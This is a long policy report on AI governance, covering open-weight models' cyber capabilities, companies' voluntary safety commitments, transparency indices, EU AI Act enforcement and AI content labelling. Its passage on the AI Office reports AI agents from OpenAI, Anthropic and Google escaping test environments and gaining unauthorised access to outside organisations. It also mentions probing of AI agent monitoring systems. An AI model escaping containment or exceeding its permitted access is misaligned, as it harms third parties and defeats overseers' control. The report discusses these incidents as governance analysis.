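A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind it on a dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi's predecessor, K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

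Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

How quickly the leading developers release their models also affects how soon open-weight versions follow. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better models in-house but take months to release them, and that Chinese developers use those months to catch up. If so, a rule requiring longer tests before release would delay the public release of a new capability but shorten the time between that release and an open-weight version. Defenders would gain from the longer tests only if they could use the model during testing.

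A head start can also end before any open-weight model catches up. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten runs. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could still restrict who used it and for what. But keeping the capability from attackers now depended on OpenAI's restraint as well as Anthropic's.

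Open-weight developers sometimes restrict access at first, too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights became public later. A developer that has accepted no rule may still add some weeks to the delay.

### What defenders can do with the time

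A delay is useful only if someone can use it to make the eventual release less harmful. A software company can repair a browser in five months, but a person whose photos are online can do very little in that time to stop someone from using a future model to make fake nude images of them.

The main test so far has been in software. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later. Anthropic published this account and has an interest in showing that its approach worked, and the figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed. Anthropic also limited the release voluntarily, so the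 episode shows what restraint can achieve but is not evidence of a rule's effect.

Finding a software flaw is close to a best-shot good, because once one team has found it and the software's maker has written a repair, every user can benefit. A few willing developers and defenders can therefore do much of this work without the outsiders' help. The repair still has to reach users, and the delay adds risk because a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw is.

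In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six versions of its Firefox browser. The research cost more than $100,000, after which each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. The team spent about as much on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which failed.

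Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this appeal as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

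Some doubt that the head start mattered much. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of disaster. This is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months on repairs that they had not started in April.

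A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the original view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent overhaul of how companies maintain software. Some of the disclosures may reflect attackers' new abilities, but vulnerabilities also become public when defenders find and fix them first.

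## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Large AI companies have made four well-known sets of safety promises since 2023. They made the first to the White House that year and the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Six companies signed the third, a White House accord, on 29 September 2026. In early December, several developers signed the fourth, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking any of these promises, and only the first two sets are old enough to judge.

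### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the parameters that would let a thief run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, research AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

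The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues divided the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on all 30 indicators. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

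The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% against 45%). Two extra months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Inflection, the one July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, which also suggests that signing early made little difference by itself.

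### Did they keep the cheap promises?

Some indicators were met by nearly every company and others by almost none:

| What the company did | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reported what its models can do | 16 |
| Joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reported what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Shared non-public information with the government | 2 |
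| Red-teamed for every risk listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Gave its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Ran a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helped citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises at the top required very little. A company that sells a model would publish what the model can do anyway, because it wants customers to know. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven could show that a forum they had joined shared information about risks.

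The commitment on marking AI content had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and received most or all of their points automatically. The average among the eight that did make such models was about 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Six of those eight help run the coalition behind the industry's main standard for marking content, so they had their own reasons to want the standard adopted.

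Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators. Good security is expensive, slows researchers' work and attracts few customers, so the low score fits the suspicion that companies keep the easy promises. But companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in public, and several of the eleven hardly develop models. Meta scored zero while it was deliberately publishing the weights of its main models. Still, each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

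Cost does not explain every failure. Helping citizens understand AI would be cheap for a large company, but no company earned the point for it. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and the average score was 34%. Secrecy doesn't explain these low scores well, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know it exists.

### Published evidence is not the same as conduct

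The scores measure what companies published, but only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, so a company may have kept the others in private. The scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

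The scores also can't show what the pledge caused. Nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, and the study has no comparison group of companies that never signed. Its automated searches covered actions since the beginning of 2023, so they could include work a company did months before it signed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report within about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. A company's account of what it would have done without the commitment is hard to check, but it would be easier soon after signing, when emails and plans from before the commitment are still easy to find.

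### Seoul and the company safety policies

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because its central promise was to publish a document. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies explaining how they would evaluate and manage severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The nonprofit METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published policies in March 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes the same twelve companies and also covers those that fell short. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's policy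 covered only AI that runs on devices. So 60% of the signatories clearly kept the promise. Those that missed the deadline seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

The pledge probably did speed up some of the twelve policies. METR's previous comparison, from August 2024, covered three policies, and most of the others came out in the months around the deadline. But the pledge did not prompt Anthropic's first policy, which was published in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. EU officials were also preparing their code of practice at the same time, and some companies may have written their policies with the coming legal duties in mind.

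A company can keep this promise with a weak policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the policies share but does not grade them. The main recent source of grades is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The indicators for the company policies came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates these policies itself, but the institute's panel gave the grades.

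Anthropic's policy received the highest grade, a B−. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The reviewers' main complaint was that the policies rarely state in numbers what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisory group. xAI's policy gives nobody clear authority to act when a model crosses a danger threshold, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

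Signing the Seoul commitments without publishing a safety framework made no visible difference to a company's grade. Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which did not, both received an F for safety frameworks. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not, both received a D−.

The reviewers were most troubled to find that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came near certain dangers, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

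A company that writes its own policy can change it and remain in compliance. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, including five from 2026 that are numbered 3.0 or later. Some revisions may be improvements, and a policy from 2023 would be out of date by now. But an assessor who checks conduct only against the current version will miss any promise the company has deleted.

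The Future of Life Institute based these grades on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and it could not verify what the companies told it. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. Some indicators reflect the institute's views more than whether companies kept their promises. For example, the information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The grades are best read as informed opinions on how good the policies are, and are weaker evidence of whether the companies follow them.

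### The White House accord of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord in September. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed it and circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan summarises. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

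1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

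Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, which set no penalties and, at first, no dates. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If he is right, the third commitment will be difficult to keep, because it depends on outsiders getting into the models.

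Londono (2026), in a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

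The government has since put more pressure on the signatories. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

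The accord may require more of some companies than its critics assume. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. They noted that Google DeepMind had no formal audit and that xAI had no audit or oversight body of any kind. Hiring an independent auditor would be a visible change for these two companies and a smaller one for Anthropic, which had already committed to some outside audits.

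The July index also provides a record of five of the six signatories, all but Nvidia, from shortly before they signed, which the 2023 pledges lacked. If xAI has a working audit in 2027, observers will know that it did not have one in mid-2026. That will not prove that the accord was the cause, because Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits and the EU has begun to enforce its own rules. Microsoft and Amazon could serve as a rough comparison, since they face many of the same laws but did not sign.

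The Dumfries House Principles will be harder to assess, because a company could sign them, change nothing and sincerely believe that it complies. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

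### What precise wording, deadlines and outside checks would add

Vague wording makes it hard even for neutral observers to agree on whether a company has kept its word. The two researchers who scored the 2023 commitments disagreed on 117 of their 480 first judgements, nearly a quarter. Two people awarding points at random, about as often as the researchers did, would have disagreed on about half. Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements and recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also recommend separate commitments for different kinds of company, so that a firm that develops no models does not promise to protect model weights.

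The accord still has this weakness. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the new controls will monitor models "around critical areas". According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), nobody has fully defined those areas. A more precise promise might be to test before every release whether a model can escape its test environment, and to tell the auditor each time a model reaches an outside system.

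California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is much more exact. It defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, one of which is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a report on day 40 is late, and nobody has to judge whether the developer took its responsibilities seriously.

Deadlines make it clear when a company has failed to keep a commitment. Until 3 December, a signatory of the accord without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. If it still has none on 1 January 2027, it will have missed an agreed date, although LaCasse notes that nobody knows what the consequences would be. Experience after Seoul suggests that a deadline helps most with companies that already intend to act. Signatories have to hire their auditors by the end of December, but no date has been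 set for the more important step of finishing the audits.

Outside verification can reveal things that a company's own documents cannot. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone studying only public documents would have given Anthropic credit for having those systems and missed the flaws. But Anthropic agreed to the test, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite one, so voluntary verification can also end up covering only companies that are willing to cooperate.

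One solution is to let someone other than the company decide what to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a law of this kind, under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies have the power to verify their claims.

Verification alone would not strengthen a weak promise. As with certification under Responsible Care, an auditor could confirm that an AI company follows its policy even when the policy requires very little. Payments from the company can also compromise the auditor's independence. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the outside groups that tested their models. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Unless the companies publish those reports, outsiders will know that an audit took place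 but not its results.

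## Which developers disclose how their models were built and tested?

Most of what outsiders know about an AI model comes from a document its developer writes, called a model card, system card or model report. A short one may give little more than the model's name, licence and benchmark scores. The longest exceed a hundred pages and outline the training data, the tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the attacks red-teamers tried, and the safeguards the developer added.

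Different readers need different information from a developer's report, so a report that serves one reader well can be almost useless to another. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes needs to know how often the summaries contain made-up facts. Researchers need enough detail about each test to repeat it. A regulator needs to know whether the developer found a danger and released the model anyway.

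### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

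*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies and one main model from each. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Neither xAI nor Midjourney disclosed anything about its training data, the risks of its models or its efforts to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. xAI had published a general safety policy after the Seoul summit, so a company can keep a promise to have a policy while disclosing nothing about the risks of a particular model.

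The 18-point fall probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. In 2024 the index scored only developers that had agreed to report on themselves. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies sent in reports in 2025 and the index team compiled reports on the other six. Those six included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, all new to the index. The 2024 average was therefore high partly because it left out companies that had refused to take part. Some of the indicators were also new in 2025.

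The 2024 edition offers some evidence that developers disclose more when asked. The first edition, in 2023, gave ten companies an average score of 37. When the team asked developers for reports a few months later, each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They might have published some of it eventually, but the timing suggests that the request prompted much of it, though only from developers that were willing to answer.

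Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, led the ranking on the White House commitments, but the five that the index scored in 2025 finished in the middle. The index team suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies commonly publish the results of their safety tests but say much less about their methods, and they rarely report how far the test questions overlap with the training data. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had memorised the answer.

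Companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed far more than others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four such companies about five times as many points as the rest on data, labour and computing power. One likely reason is that a bank's lawyers, unlike someone who downloads a chatbot, ask where a model's training data came from before the bank signs a contract.

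### Late and missing reports

A report is most useful before people begin to rely on a model, but some arrive later or never. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. A company that has promised to report on its important releases can withhold a report without breaking that promise by deciding that a release is experimental or not important enough.

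Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. By September, Uuk had reported concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* about whether OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 complied with the Act. A year later many developers had still published only sketchy information about their data or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

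Disclosure varies as much among open-weight developers as among closed ones. IBM's top-scoring model, Granite 3.3, is open-weight. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model explained the training method in detail but contained little about safety. The peer-reviewed version published in *Nature* that September included more about safety.

Open weights let outsiders run tests that the developer skipped, as British and American government testers did with Kimi K3. But weights don't reveal what data went into the model or what the developer knew before releasing it.

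### Why silence should be bad news

Economic theory gives reason to expect more disclosure than this. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove their quality will reveal it voluntarily, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If every developer is silent, customers expect 50, so each developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones then average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst developers have nothing to gain by publishing. If it worked perfectly, a disclosure rule would be unnecessary, because customers could already identify the worst developers by their silence.

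A cost of publishing stops the process early. Let *c* be that cost and *t* the quality at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. Silent developers lie between 0 and *t*, so customers expect *t*/2 from them, and

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 10, the lowest 20% stay silent. Now suppose that half the customers never notice a missing report and still expect 50 from a silent developer. The equation becomes

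*t* − 10 = ½ × 50 + ½ × *t*/2,

and *t* rises to about 47. Nearly half the developers now stay silent, including some whose work is close to average.

Salad dressing labels followed a similar pattern. The economist Alan Mathios studied a sample of dressings from New York supermarkets before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. All the low-fat dressings had labels, and most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, which would not have happened under full unravelling. After labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about them when they were unlabelled.

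AI safety is a harder case than salad dressing, because it fails to meet most of the argument's conditions:

| What unravelling needs | What happens in AI safety |
|---|---|
| Readers know that the developer has the information | A developer that skipped a test has no result to publish, and its silence looks the same as hiding a bad result |
| Readers can verify what the developer publishes | Few reports explain the methods well enough for anyone to repeat the tests |
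| Publishing is cheap | Details of training data can help rivals and people suing over copyright, and details of a weakness can help attackers |
| Readers notice silence and assume the worst | Some business customers do, but most chatbot users never look for a report |
| Readers can reward or punish the developer | Customers can, but much of the harm would fall on other people |

The last condition matters most. A software company choosing a coding model cares whether it writes good code. If the model can also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the damage falls on the hospital, which may have no dealings with the developer. The software company might buy the model even if it understood that risk perfectly.

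If a disclosure rule makes developers publish the results of any safety test they run, but doesn't require them to run any, it gives them a reason to test less. The rule therefore also needs to require specific tests, or at least make developers say which ones they did not run.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code

A legal duty to disclose applies however customers react. California and New York have passed such laws for frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act covers a wider group. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also document the model, though open-source developers are exempt from much of this unless their models are among the most advanced. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale harms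 such as help with weapons.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary to sign, but the duties it covers bind every provider. Signing changes only how a company shows that it complies. A signatory can do so by following the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must find another way to convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

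Much of the documentation under the code goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, rather than to the public. Even if the regulator learns a great deal, a customer may therefore learn little from knowing that a developer has signed.

By September 2026 the code had 21 full signatories. They included six large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM) and some of Europe's best known, such as Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Most of the others were smaller or more specialised companies, such as Cohere and Writer. An earlier list had 28 names. Eight of them, including Lawise and re-inventa, are no longer listed, and one new name has been added. These changes affect the code's reach much less than whether Meta or Alibaba signs.

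xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright provisions overreached. Its choice fits its record of disclosing nothing about its training data. It had been just as silent in public about risks, but the safety chapter mainly requires reports to the AI Office, so xAI could sign it without promising to tell the public much.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainties for developers and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The complaint about scope could be reasonable, since a code can recommend a practice that the law does not spell out. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the code has to find its own way to prove it complies with the Act.

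None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, is on the list. The Act still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. But if such a company ignored a fine and had no assets in Europe, the EU could face the same difficulty it has had with Clearview.

Willingness to disclose also depends on who is asking. Meta sent the Transparency Index a report on its model but refused to sign the code. Mistral signed the code but did not send the index a report, so the index team compiled one.

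### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its chapters in another way. If this reading is right, the code has become a standard even for companies that rejected it.

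Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal requests. The code has never had 30 signatories, so some of these companies must not have signed it. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can then be fined, which raises *k* for companies that had ignored the informal requests.

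Companies that signed have still faced scrutiny. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

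The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. Both companies are cooperative by most measures, but the law has still required more from them than they offered, and it is not yet public whether they have since provided more.

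The Act may not cover the incidents. The models escaped during tests, and lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case that Google reported in September, when a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. If the lawyers are right, a developer could have to document a model it sells but not an accident that happened during the model's testing.

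The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. So far its known actions are requests for information.

The office also has few people to check the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. The office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models. A whistleblower could tell it about a test that a developer ran but left out of its report, which readers could not discover from the report itself.

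## Do labels reach the AI content that is meant to deceive?

Labels on AI content have the same problem as developers' reports, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to stay silent. A travel blogger who illustrates a post with an AI-generated beach loses little by admitting it. Someone who fakes a photo of a flooded town to collect donations needs viewers to believe it, so a label would ruin the scheme.

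AI content is sometimes labelled even when the person posting it would never have admitted to using AI. AI tools can mark their output automatically, and social media platforms can turn those marks into labels.

### How a label reaches the viewer

Automatic labelling takes four steps:

1. An AI tool adds a mark to the file it produces.
2. The file keeps the mark while people save, edit and share it.
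3. A platform reads the mark when someone uploads the file.
4. The platform shows a label, and the viewer notices and understands it.

Some marks are metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, a tool records how it made or edited a file, then adds a digital signature that ties the record to that file. If someone later changes the record or the picture, software can detect the mismatch.

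Other marks, called watermarks, are faint patterns in the content itself that a matching detector can find. The pattern is in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words.

Either type of mark can be lost by accident or removed deliberately, and metadata is especially easy to lose. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Anyone who saved such a post and shared it elsewhere would usually pass on a file with fewer marks than the original.

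Readers can infer very little from a missing mark. A photo from an old phone has no C2PA record, and neither does a fake whose maker removed the record or used a tool that never added one.

Losses at each step also compound. If each of the four steps worked nine times in ten, only about 66% of AI images (0.9⁴) would reach viewers with a label they noticed and understood.

### Which tools mark their output

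Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators before the EU's marking rules applied. They made at least two images with each, including one of "a PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Nineteen generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, five of them only to some images.

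Eight of the ten companies that ran tools on their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of the companies that added marks also own a large platform, such as a social network or search engine. They benefit from being able to recognise AI content because they may want to keep it out of their feeds and training data, so the difference looks like a selection effect.

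Stability AI and Black Forest Labs offered watermarking with their image models, but many apps that smaller companies built on those models produced images without a detectable watermark.

Visible labels were rarer still. The share of systems that visibly labelled deepfakes is 8% in the paper's abstract but 18% in its results section. The difference appears to come from five systems that added a label but let users avoid it by choosing an option or paying for a subscription. Only four systems always added one. Paid plans without labels are convenient for advertisers, but they also let people who intend to deceive avoid the label.

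### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI systems must put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text their systems produce. Anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake must visibly disclose that they did. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*.

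The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, whatever the creator's intention. But the disclosure duty covers only content made as part of someone's job, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Someone who makes a fake photo of a flood for fun and posts it in a personal capacity need not label it under Article 50. A professional scammer falls under the duty, but is already breaking fraud laws and is unlikely to obey this one.

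The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with the AI Act and adds no obligations beyond it. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November, 266 had signed, but only 103 of them had signed the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). Those 103 include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, which are unlikely sources of deepfakes. xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI and TikTok were not on the marking list, although Article 50 of the Act still binds them if they offer generative AI tools in the EU.

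Meta also signed, though it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. It had labelled AI content on its platforms since 2024, so this code probably required less of it.

Text watermarks provide better evidence that the law changed something. *Indicator Watermarking* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) found one at Google but none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back, partly because it feared the watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Several other large providers were making the same change to comply with the Act. Anthropic, a cooperative actor, had not watermarked text voluntarily but agreed to do so when the law required it, and a selection effect alone cannot explain that change.

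A watermark does little against someone determined to deceive, who can choose a model without one. Very short texts are also a problem, because watermarking them would reduce their quality. One of the people who led drafting of the code puts the threshold at about 150 words, and many social media posts are shorter.

A watermark is also of little use to people who can't check for it. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a public detector. The online publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then looked for detectors at 13 companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own tool.

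### How well platforms read the marks

Indicator had tested the platforms twice before the EU rules applied. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

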